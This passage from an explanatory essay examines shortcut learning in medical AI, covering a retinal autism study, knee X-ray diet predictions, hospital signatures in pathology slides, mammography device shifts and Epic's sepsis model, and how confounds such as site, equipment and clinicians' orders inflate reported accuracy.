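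There is direct evidence that the two sets of files differed. Most of the controls' photographs had panels at the top and bottom showing details such as age, sex and examination date. Kim and colleagues cropped the top and bottom tenths of each image to remove them. This was sensible, but if the panels were mostly on one group's images, the two groups had probably gone through different software or export settings. Cropping would not remove other effects of that difference, such as compression. If the original files also differed in size, shrinking them all to 224 × 224 pixels could leave one group slightly sharper than the other, and sharpness was one of the cues that separated the positive and negative images in COVIDx.

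Some differences between the two groups' photographs may come from the children rather than the equipment. The controls had visited an eye department, and children seldom have their retinas photographed without a reason. The team excluded diseases that might affect the retina, such as glaucoma, but does not list short sight among its examples. Short sight can change the appearance of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Autistic children may also find it harder to keep still, which could blur their photographs. A network could then use the blur to identify autistic children without detecting any sign of autism in the retina.

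### The case for a real signal

The main argument for the result is that earlier studies had found differences in the retinas of autistic people. Several found a thinner layer of nerve fibres, and Kim and colleagues point out that its thickness correlates with the size of the optic disc. They also cite differences in brain regions that handle vision, and retinal changes in mice with mutations in genes linked to autism. These findings make some signal in the retina plausible, but they are differences between averages, and two groups can have different averages while most of their members overlap. An ordinary photograph is also a poor way to measure the layer's thickness, and the team itself recommends a technique that images the retina in depth for future work on severity.

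The team matched the groups by age and sex. Each had 392 boys and 87 girls, with an average age of 7.8 years. This rules out the mistake in the COVID-19 studies that compared adult patients with small children, but it does not control for differences in the room, the camera or the date. Matching on age and sex alone had also failed to reveal the problem with the Mount Sinai hip fracture model.

Kim and colleagues list using a single hospital as a limitation, but add that it controlled for variation from photography settings. That would be true if everyone had been photographed with the same camera during the same months. But settings can differ within a hospital, as they did between Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department.

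The paper's strongest evidence seems to be an erasing experiment. The team made heat maps of the areas that mattered most to the networks, then blacked out the least important parts of each photograph in steps of 5%. The AUC barely changed even when 95% of the image was gone. Only the area around the optic disc remained, and the team concluded that it is crucial for recognising autism.

The experiment shows that the networks can make their predictions from the area alone, but not that they use its anatomy. A difference in colour, brightness, sharpness or noise that affects the whole photograph also affects the optic disc. The hospital signature in the pneumonia study was also spread across the image. *Mask of Truth* (2025), which tested networks on partly masked chest X-rays and eye photographs, warns that a network can focus on the correct region of an eye photograph without using the correct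 feature.

Erasing the optic disc and keeping the rest would have been more informative. If the AUC had stayed at 1.00, the disc could not have been crucial, and a cue spread over the whole picture would have become much more likely. Researchers have tried this with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. *Augmented Decisions* (2025), a review of AI for the disease, reports that a network's AUC fell from 0.94 to about 0.88 when the disc was completely masked. A network can therefore do well without the part of the eye where a doctor would look first. Such a result does not prove that there is a shortcut, though, because the review attributes it to signs in the surrounding retina.

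Kim and colleagues also gave their networks 962 photographs of diseased eyes from a public collection. The average entropy rose from 0.01 to 0.8, which the team took as a sign that the networks could detect images unlike their training data. One would expect this rise from networks that had learned about retinas, but also from networks that had learned to distinguish the two Severance settings, because the new photographs came from neither.

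The public collection also had 38 photographs of healthy eyes, which the team left out because its own data already included typically developing people. These would have been more useful. A network that recognises typical retinas should confidently classify nearly all of them as typical, while one that recognises the ophthalmology department's photographs would have no basis for doing so. Correct classifications would therefore have been evidence for the team's interpretation, although errors could have had other causes, such as a difference in age.

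The paper also describes the networks as well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right. Its evidence is a Brier score of 0, which is perfect because the score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. However, in all four of the paper's severity results, the Brier score equals one minus the accuracy (for example, a score of 0.34 with an accuracy of 0.66). This happens when someone rounds each prediction to yes or no before calculating the score. If the team did the same for the autism results, the Brier score of 0 shows only that the networks made no errors, which the accuracy already showed.

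### Comparisons among the autistic participants

The study included two further tasks, in which networks had to separate autistic people with severe symptoms from those with milder ones. The networks could not use the setting to tell the groups apart as easily, because all the participants had been photographed under the same arrangements. The two measures of severity were the ADOS-2, an assessment by a trained professional, and the SRS-2, a questionnaire that a caregiver usually fills in.

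| Task | Photographs | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Did the setting differ between the groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic or typically developing | 1,890 | 1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) | Yes |
| Severe or milder, ADOS-2 | 305 | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) | No |
| Severe or milder, SRS-2 | 556 | 0.44 (0.38 to 0.50) | No |

When the setting was the same for both groups, the networks did moderately well on one scale and no better than guessing on the other. In the erasing experiment, they needed 70% of the image to reach an AUC of 0.70 on the ADOS-2 task, whereas 5% had been enough to recognise autism almost perfectly.

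One would expect this if the setting had produced the perfect score, but there are other explanations. Separating severe from milder autism may be harder than separating autism from typical development. The severity scores also contain errors, and Kim and colleagues suggest that a questionnaire that a caregiver completes in a few dozen minutes is less accurate than a professional's assessment. Finally, the severity networks had fewer photographs to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because the autism networks remained accurate when the team restricted them to the youngest children, who must have been a small part of the sample.

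The contrast is a bigger problem for the team's own account of the retina. Kim and colleagues argue that retinal changes increase with symptom severity, and cite a study in which the nerve fibre layer was thinner in the group with higher ADOS scores. If that is right, a network that detects these changes well enough to recognise autism perfectly should also be good at ranking autistic people by severity. The perfect score for autism and the weak scores for severity are easier to explain if autism changes the retina in an all-or-nothing way, or if the networks made little use of the retina.

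The room was perfectly associated with the diagnosis. The networks could probably detect it, since networks easily recognise machines and departments in other kinds of image, but the study's published results do not include a test of this. Even if they could, that would not show that they relied on it, so Thinking Person's Guide to Autism goes too far in calling it "obvious" that they did. The suspicion is still well founded, and it is enough to make the AUC of 1.00 useless as an estimate of how well the method would work on children who had all sat in the same room.

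Further work has nevertheless built on claims of near-perfect detection. In 2026, Smithsonian Magazine profiled Edward Kang, a high school student who had won second place in a national science competition with a tool to detect autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from the retina. He said that telling autistic from neurotypical people was "not very difficult", since existing studies had come close to 100% accuracy, and that telling one disorder from another was harder and clinically more important. He is right about the clinical need, but telling autistic from neurotypical people may look easy only because of how researchers collected the photographs.

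### Refried beans and beer

For the knee study, published in Scientific Reports in 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained ResNet18, a small standard network, to predict from X-rays whether a person avoided refried beans and whether they avoided beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project on worn joints. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that there were over 25,000 images. The AUCs were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

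These scores are far from perfect, but 0.73 is about what the photoacoustic networks achieved for narrowed leg arteries, a disease that does affect the tissue in the image. The same AUC for the risk of future knee pain might not surprise anyone. Hill and colleagues write that the networks had found no "hidden truth" about beans or beer in the knee, but also that the predictions were not due to "mere chance", which distinguishes this failure from overfitting.

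An earlier conference paper by members of the same group helps explain how the predictions were possible. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on the same collection to identify which clinical centre an X-ray came from. The network was right more than 95% of the time. Patients' characteristics and outcomes also differed between the centres. If diet differed too, a network could recognise the centre and predict what people there tended to eat.

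By the formula for a single yes-or-no cue, an AUC of 0.63 requires the cue to be 26 percentage points more common in one group than in the other. That would happen, for instance, if 60% of the people who avoided beans and 34% of the rest came from a particular set of centres. An AUC of 0.73 requires a gap of 46 points, which seems large for the centre alone, so the beer prediction probably combined several cues.

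Some of those cues may have been in the knee itself. Drinking beer leaves no known mark on a knee X-ray, but the image can contain information about the patient that helps predict whether they drink it. Men, for example, have larger knee bones than women on average and are more likely to drink beer, so a network could do better than chance by using bone size. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), a critique of the language people use about AI, therefore goes too far in saying that the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding.

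Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* mentions cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. Hill adds that the network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. This matters for the autism study because the year alone could have separated most of the controls from the autistic participants. Eye photographs, like X-rays, depend on equipment that hospitals replace over time.

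Dartmouth Health describes the researchers' attempts to remove these cues as "only marginally successful". Hill says that when they prevented the network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had not used before. ZME Science also reports that the problem persisted after extensive preprocessing and normalisation of the images.

This makes sense if several cues carry much the same information. Suppose the marker, the contrast and the sharpness of an image each reveal the centre. While the marker is visible, the network may give the other two little weight because they add almost nothing. If the network is then trained with the marker covered, it can give more weight to the contrast instead. The score therefore falls only slightly, even though the network had been relying on the marker. For the same reason, cropping the text panels from the eye photographs is weak evidence that no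 cue remained.

The networks also had saliency maps, including one that marked the parts of a knee that supposedly indicated whether the patient ate refried beans. A map that highlights a plausible place, such as the optic disc, is therefore weak evidence that a network is detecting disease.

### Implausible targets as a test

Researchers can use the same idea to check their own data. They keep the images, the network and the training procedure, but replace the disease label with something the body part cannot show, such as a dietary habit. If the network predicts the new label better than chance on unseen patients, the images must contain cues linked to it indirectly, through the site, the equipment, the date or the kind of patient. Epidemiologists have long used a similar check, called a negative control, in which they look for an effect on an outcome that the treatment could not have influenced.

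The AUC from such a test doesn't measure how much a disease model depends on shortcuts, because a cue that predicts beer drinking may have little connection with arthritis, and vice versa. An AUC of 0.5 doesn't rule out shortcuts in the data either. In the autism study, the choice of room depended on the diagnosis, so a network trained to predict beer drinking among the autistic participants might do no better than chance, even though the room could still be used to identify who was autistic. To detect a suspected cue, the test needs a target that would vary with it.

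It is also hard to decide which predictions are implausible. A network can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which few doctors would have expected, so a surprising prediction may be a discovery. Hill, quoted by Dartmouth Health, says the burden of proof "goes way up" when researchers use a network to find patterns that nobody knew about. For a known sign such as a fracture, a radiologist can check whether the network has marked the right place. No expert can do this for autism in the retina, so the evidence has to come from how the researchers collect the images.

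A fairly small experiment could provide that evidence for the autism networks. The hospital could photograph several dozen typically developing children in the dedicated room, with the equipment and procedure it used for the autistic participants, and run the networks on the pictures without retraining them. The networks should classify nearly all of these children as typically developing if they had learned to recognise autism, but most of them as autistic if they had learned to recognise the setting.

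## Cancer slides: the laboratory's stain and scanner

A slide of tumour tissue goes through several processing steps before it becomes an image, whereas a retinal photograph needs only one camera and one operator. Every laboratory does the slide-processing steps a little differently.

A technician preserves the tissue by freezing it or by fixing it in formalin and embedding it in paraffin wax. Each method damages the tissue differently. The technician then cuts a thin slice and stains it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The colours depend on the stain recipe and on how long the slice stays in each dye. Finally, a scanner makes a digital image, which varies with the machine's calibration, the magnification and the file compression. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* adds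 slice thickness and the scanner's optics to these sources of variation. Together, these differences give each laboratory a site signature.

### Recognising the hospital

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examines this signature in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of more than 20,000 slides with clinical and genetic data on the patients. Many pathology models are trained on it, tested on it, or both.

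The team trained a network to identify which hospital had submitted each slide, using slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The average AUC for telling one hospital from the rest ranged from 0.964 for a type of lung cancer to 0.998 for a type of kidney cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients and their tumours averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of this result.

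Researchers often try to remove stain differences with stain normalisation, which shifts the colours of every image towards a common standard. Howard and colleagues tried several methods, including conversion to greyscale, but the average AUC for recognising the hospital stayed above 0.85 with every method. Normalisation mainly changes overall colour and brightness. It had little effect on texture (how neighbouring pixels vary together), which also differed between hospitals. Standardising texture too would be risky, because it carries much of the information about the tumour.

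Many of the features that models predict also varied between hospitals in TCGA. Tumour stage, for example, varied in all six cancers. Such differences can be large. *XDEEP-MSI* (2021) describes a system that predicts microsatellite instability (MSI) in colorectal cancer. MSI, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, was present in 34% of the cases from one hospital and 7.4% of those from the study's other source. If the two had supplied equal numbers of cases, a program that recognised only the source would have predicted MSI with an AUC of 0.70.

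### Keeping each hospital's slides together

To measure how much models gained from the signature, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 features, such as mutations, tumour grade and the patient's ancestry. They used cross-validation: they divided the patients into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third, then rotated so that each group was tested once.

They did this in two ways. In the standard version, patients from one hospital could be in all three groups. In the other, which the team calls preserved-site cross-validation, all of a hospital's patients stayed in one group, so the network was never tested on a hospital it had trained on. The team used an optimisation program to group the hospitals so that the feature was about equally common in each group.

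The AUC fell by 0.069 on average when each hospital's slides stayed together. Of the 56 features that networks could predict in the standard version, 51 scored lower, and 20 were no longer detectable. The table gives some examples.

| Feature | Cancer | Standard | Hospitals kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
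| *RNF43* mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| *RHOA* mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous tumour type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

A score could fall even if the network had not used the signature. Slides from a new laboratory look unfamiliar, which could make real signs harder to recognise, though this would probably also have lowered the scores for tumour grade and hormone receptors, which barely changed. Some of the mutations are rare, so their scores are imprecise. A real association that exists at only one hospital would also disappear in this test.

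The slides from the University of Chicago provide more direct evidence. It was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. The team had slides from 17 of these patients and from three with European ancestry. Networks trained with the standard method wrongly assigned African ancestry to those three more often than networks that had never seen slides from Chicago. This would happen if the networks had learned to associate the Chicago stain with African ancestry, but three patients is a very small sample.

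### Foundation models and PathoROB

Most pathology models now start from a foundation model, which learns from slides without diagnostic labels. One common method, DINO, gives a network different crops of the same image and trains it to produce similar features for them. The crops share not only tissue but also a stain and scanner, so encoding the laboratory's stain and scanner can help the network match them.

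De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a robustness index to measure whether the tissue or the laboratory matters more in these features. It starts from an image and finds the $k$ other images whose features are most similar. As *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) explains, the index is then

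$$\text{RI}_k = \frac{\text{neighbours of the same biological class}}{\text{neighbours from the same medical centre}}.$$

If 30 of an image's 50 nearest neighbours show its cancer type and 40 come from its centre, the index is 30/40, or 0.75. Only one of the ten models that de Jong and colleagues tested, Virchow2, scored above 1.

A score of 1 is not always neutral, however. In a data set with equal numbers of images from two cancer types and ten centres, 50 random neighbours would include about 25 of the same type and five from the same centre, so a model that had learned nothing would have an index of 5. With two types and two centres, random neighbours would give an index of 1, so 1 is neutral in that case.

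PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in June 2026, uses balanced data sets, including 94 combinations of two classes and two centres. It covers about 100,000 image patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where some of the team work. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) explains that PathoROB's index measures how far biological features outweigh the centre's signature among an image's neighbours. A score of 1 would mean full robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 in an earlier version of the study.

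BIFOLD reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. The index is still worth calculating because the hospital can be far more prominent in one model's features than in another's. Phikon-v2's features separated images from two Dutch hospitals mainly by hospital, while Virchow2's separated them mainly into tumour and normal tissue, and only then by hospital.

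The ranking of models also seems fairly stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) used a different measure on 20 models and three benchmarks, and the rankings on different data sets had a correlation of about 0.90.

Neither index measures how much a finished classifier will rely on the hospital. The chest X-ray study by Kim and colleagues found that sex was easy to read from a model's features but contributed almost nothing to the predictions. A classifier trained on balanced data can likewise give the hospital little weight. Image search, which retrieves the slides most similar to a new one, is more likely to be affected by the hospital because it often uses the distances between features directly. If the nearest slides come from the same laboratory rather than the same kind of tumour, the pathologist gets the wrong comparison cases.

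Classifiers, too, can fail when the hospital and the label are linked in their training data. In an example from BIFOLD, a model confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. One patch does not show how common such errors are, but according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, de Jong and colleagues found that their models' mistakes were not random and could be attributed to misleading images from the same centre.

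### Inferring one tumour feature from another

Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) found that a model can also rely on the wrong feature of the tumour itself. Their study, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, was led from the University of Warwick and covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. It tested models that predict biomarkers, which are molecular features that help doctors choose a treatment.

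One such biomarker is a mutation in the *BRAF* gene. In colorectal cancer, this mutation often occurs together with MSI, which changes how the tumour looks under a microscope, so a model can predict a *BRAF* mutation by recognising MSI. Tumours with MSI often respond to immunotherapy, while doctors treat *BRAF* mutations with a combination that includes drugs against the mutated protein. If a patient has only one of the two, the model's prediction could therefore lead to the wrong treatment.

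Relying on MSI to predict *BRAF* mutations differs from recognising a laboratory. The stain has nothing to do with the tumour, and its association with a label can disappear when a hospital buys a new scanner. MSI and *BRAF* mutations occur together for biological reasons, so their association is likely to hold at many hospitals. Prediction of *BRAF* mutations largely passed Howard and colleagues' test. Keeping each hospital's slides together when splitting the data would not expose reliance on MSI, because the same association usually appears in slides from a new hospital.

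Dawood and colleagues instead calculated the AUC separately for patients with and without MSI. Suppose that 60% of tumours with a *BRAF* mutation and 10% of those without one have MSI. A program that detects only MSI will have an AUC of (1 + 0.60 − 0.10)/2 = 0.75 for *BRAF* overall, but 0.5 within each group. The same arithmetic applies to a program that detects only the hospital, so splitting the test cases into subgroups can expose either shortcut. In replies to reviewers, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026), the team recommends planning such subgroups by site as well as by grade and related mutations. In an archive like TCGA, though, many hospitals contributed too few patients for a separate AUC, so keeping each hospital's slides together is more practical.

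The models scored lower within subgroups. In breast cancer, the AUC for mutations in the *TP53* gene was 0.84 overall but about 0.73 among tumours of the same grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look). Training on fewer patients may explain some of this drop, because the team trained a new model for each grade.

The team also took *TP53* models trained on endometrial cancers from TCGA and tested them on CPTAC, a separate collection. Both models in the table use features from TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports.

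| Model | TCGA, all | TCGA, high grade | CPTAC, all | CPTAC, high grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several together | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The AUC of another of the team's models fell from 0.70 to 0.36 between the high-grade tumours of the two collections. The team's explanation is that *TP53* mutations were more common in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less common in them in CPTAC. This could account for much of the fall across all tumours, but it explains the fall among high-grade tumours less completely, because a change in prevalence alone does not alter an AUC. Slide preparation and finer differences in how abnormal the tumours looked could also have contributed.

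A pathologist's grade is also a useful baseline. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that AI scored just over 80% on certain tasks, compared with about 75% for grade alone. If these scores are AUCs, the difference is more substantial than it looks. By the bell-curve calculation used for hip fractures, raising an AUC from 0.75 to 0.80 requires an independent signal with an AUC of 0.69 on its own. The models may therefore detect something beyond grade, but a doctor who already knows the grade gains much less than a score of 80% suggests.

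### What larger training sets have changed

Training sets have grown almost 300-fold, from 10,678 slides for HIPT, an early foundation model, to 3.1 million for Virchow2, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*. This growth seems to have made models more robust. Larger models trained on more varied data were among the best on PathoROB, as were models that learn from images and text together. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness.

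It is hard to tell whether the number of slides or their variety made the difference. The first Virchow was trained on 1.5 million slides from one New York cancer centre. Virchow2 was trained on twice as many, including slides from institutions around the world.

A model's size alone probably doesn't determine how robust it is to differences in stain and scanner. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, beat larger models on a test with varied stains and scanners. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training aimed at these differences raised every model's PathoROB robustness index, generally towards 0.9.

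The signature has become less prominent in the best models but has not disappeared. Every model tested on PathoROB had some robustness deficit. *HERO* (2026), the technical report for a model trained on about 575,000 slides, still says that such models generally encode the laboratory's traces alongside biology.

Adding more slides may help even less with the biological shortcuts. Dawood and colleagues argue that a model would need examples of nearly every plausible combination of biomarkers to learn each one separately. When two mutations seldom occur apart, researchers have to search for the few patients who have only one, whereas they can break the link between a scanner and a diagnosis by scanning the same slides on several machines.

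## In hospital use: breast screening and sepsis alerts

A hospital using a model has less control over its data than researchers who can rescan their slides. Its images and records change whenever a manufacturer updates a machine or doctors change what they order. Breast screening and sepsis alerts are two well-documented examples. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and hundreds of American hospitals use software that warns of it.

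### Mammograms from two countries

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, trained a network to detect breast cancer on mammograms (breast X-rays) from Washington University in St. Louis and OPTIMAM, a British collection. In the test set, cancer was present in 0.9% of the American screening exams and 31.4% of the British ones, because OPTIMAM contains extra cancer cases.

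One possible cue was the view marker, a label on the image that gives the side of the body and the angle. The team erased the breast from every image, left only the markers and trained a network to predict cancer from them. Its AUC was 0.691 on the American exams but only 0.542 on the British ones. (The paper's abstract gives only the first figure.)

In the American data, images without a marker were about twice as likely to show cancer as images with one, and the team attributes the score to this. The difference probably explains only part of the score. By the published image counts, 43% of the American cancer images and 24% of the others had no marker, so a program that checked only for a marker would have an AUC of about (1 + 0.43 − 0.24)/2 = 0.59. The network may also have used the wording or position of the markers. However, this AUC is only roughly comparable with the network's score,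 because an exam's score combines several images.

This cue-only test shows that a model could use the markers, but the team's actual cancer detector could not, because the researchers removed everything outside the breast before training it.

The detector could still use an exam's country of origin as a cue. A separate network identified the source of an image with an AUC of 0.954. The detector's AUC was 0.945 on the pooled exams but lower within each country, so pooling inflated the score, as it did in the pneumonia study. A program that recognised only the country would have scored about 0.88 on the pooled exams.

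The team then retrained the detector, first drawing cancers and healthy exams equally from both countries so that the country no longer predicted cancer. The team then also left out diagnostic exams, which doctors order to investigate a symptom or an earlier finding. In the American data, cancer was about ten times as common in diagnostic exams as in screening exams.

| Training data | Both countries pooled | American exams | British exams |
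|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| Countries balanced | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.918 |
| Countries balanced, screening exams only | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

The pooled score fell at each step while the score in each country rose or held steady, so the detector with the best pooled score was the worst one within each country. The second step had this effect even though it discarded 2,617 of the 3,467 American cancers in the training data. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the test set had only 102 American cancers.

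The published figures imply that the original detector ranked a British exam with cancer above a healthy American exam about 98% of the time, but an American exam with cancer above a healthy British exam only about 61% of the time. After the team balanced the countries, these shares were about 93% and 84%. As in the prevalence-gap experiment on pneumonia, this change is good evidence that the original detector used the country. But every test image came from one of the two training sources, so the study can't show how any of the detectors would perform at a third hospital.

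### A software upgrade in Scotland

Mia, a commercial program that reads mammograms, ranked 55,916 screening exams from the Grampian region of Scotland very well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the threshold its developer had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%.

The developer used some of the Scottish exams to calculate a new threshold. Even then, Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five X-ray machines, at different times, although nobody had changed Mia itself. Information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrades and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

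The radiologists' recall rate hardly changed, and they caught a similar share of the cancers before and after, so a sudden change in the women's health is unlikely to explain the jump. The different dates make most other causes unlikely too. With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women and caught 277 of the 303 cancers found by screening. The jump affected no patients because Mia was reading past images.

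Results for the same product elsewhere were more reassuring. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* describes a simulation in which the program was one of two readers for each exam. For every make of machine and every site, the results were at least non-inferior to those of two human readers, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. A human reader can overrule some of the program's false alarms, so double reading may hide part of a machine's effect on the program.

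### Why a jump in recalls does not prove a shortcut

The Scottish upgrade shows that Mia was sensitive to how the machine's software processed the images. Mia relied on a shortcut only if it had learned in training that images with a certain look tended to come from women with cancer. The upgrade may instead have made normal tissue look more like a tumour, for instance by increasing the contrast, or produced images unlike any Mia had processed before. A new device can also blur the real signs of disease.

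A simple calculation shows the difference between a shift in all the scores and a loss of real signal. Suppose a program's scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for healthy women and 2.3 for women with cancer. The clinic sets the threshold so that the program recalls 10% of healthy women.

| Effect of the new device | AUC | Healthy women recalled | Cancers caught |
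|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 10% | 85% |
| Raises every score by 0.7 | 0.95 | 28% | 96% |
| Halves the gap between the groups | 0.79 | 10% | 45% |

Changing the threshold fully corrects the shift in the second row but can't restore the accuracy lost in the third. Mia's results look more like the second row, because its AUC was high and new thresholds eliminated most of the extra recalls. Either a shortcut based on the look of the images or a harmless change in contrast could cause such a shift.

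A Swiss study seems to include both effects. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested ProFound AI, another commercial program, on 22,673 mammograms from three models of machine. The program scores each exam from 0 to 100. The team first chose the best single threshold for all three machine models and then the best one for each.

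| Machine | Median score, all exams | Median score, cancers found at screening | Cancers caught, single threshold | Cancers caught, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 75 | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 8 | 74 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 28 | 65.7% | 77.1% |

Scores from the Philips machine were about 10 points lower on average, even after the team adjusted for breast density, age and other differences between the women. Lowering the threshold for this machine recovered some but not all of the missed cancers. The Philips results are imprecise because they are based on 35 cancers.

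Blum and colleagues suspect that the program had too little training on Philips images. An executive of the company that makes it said that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. The researchers also mention differences in image processing and in how staff position the breast. The program could have learned a shortcut only if cancer was rarer among the Philips images in its training data, and nobody outside the company can check that.

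### How a record reveals what doctors suspect

Sepsis models use the electronic patient record instead of an image, so they can receive care-process variables directly. The record includes test results and also shows that someone ordered the tests.

Sicker patients have fuller records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care in *Hidden in plain sight* (2014). Patients with life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients, and medication orders on about seven times as many. A model could therefore identify many of the sickest patients from the number of entries alone.

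The time of a test is informative too. Staff usually take routine blood samples in the early morning so that the results are ready for doctors' rounds. A doctor who orders the same test late in the evening probably has a particular reason to worry. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms, the time of day when a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. A model that receives the time of the order can therefore raise a patient's risk score before the laboratory has run the test.

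Researchers have made the same mistake. The review describes a study that attributed a daily pattern in the blood glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the pattern arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

Removing the order times does not remove all of this information, because gaps in the record also show which tests doctors thought unnecessary. The model in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses records in which another program has filled the gaps with estimated values. The filled-in records still partly reveal the pattern of testing, so the researchers measured separately how much that pattern contributes.

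A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (which show whether bacteria are growing in the blood) and a test for lactate, a substance that often rises in severe illness. If a model gives weight to these orders, its score will rise just after the doctor has begun to act.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model was a logistic regression that gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and its inputs included antibiotics. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites several outside evaluations that found the model predicted sepsis poorly.

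In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) investigated how much of the model's performance depended on what doctors had already done. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and calculated the AUC from the model's highest score before a certain cut-off in each stay. They also built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits but no doctors' orders.

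| Scores counted | Epic model's AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Comparison model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | Not reported |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Before any of the four kinds of order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

The first row includes scores from after the patient had met the criteria for sepsis, which is too late for a warning. At the strictest cut-off, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so an alert at that stage was almost no help in identifying who had it.

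The strictest cut-off matters because doctors had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis cases. Blood culture orders made the largest difference. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the blood culture order, the AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 when they counted scores from before the order for fluids.

The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, but only 0.06 of that drop seems to come from the model's use of orders. The comparison model had no access to the orders, and its AUC still fell by 0.09, probably because there is less information early in a stay and the patient may not yet look ill.

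The method may also have understated both models' performance. It used each patient's highest score, and a patient with more scores has more chances of a high one. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within about five hours, while the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours. If the patients without sepsis were scored over much longer periods, their highest scores would tend to be higher, which could help to explain an AUC below 0.5.

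Jenna Wiens, who led the research, told reporters that her team suspected some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Becker's Hospital Review published her remark and a reply from Epic, which cited published studies showing that the model had improved patients' outcomes at hospitals with other ways of working.

Both claims could be true. An alert may help even when one doctor already suspects sepsis, for instance by prompting a pharmacist to prepare the antibiotics sooner. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics sooner when a hospital used the model.

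### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version in November 2022, which EHRIntelligence describes as a response to critical evaluations. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own past patients. It still uses some care-process variables. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists the medicines staff have given and the procedures they have performed among the model's inputs.

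Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They calculated the AUC using scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and then using scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. For each health system, they also found the threshold that would catch 60% of the cases.

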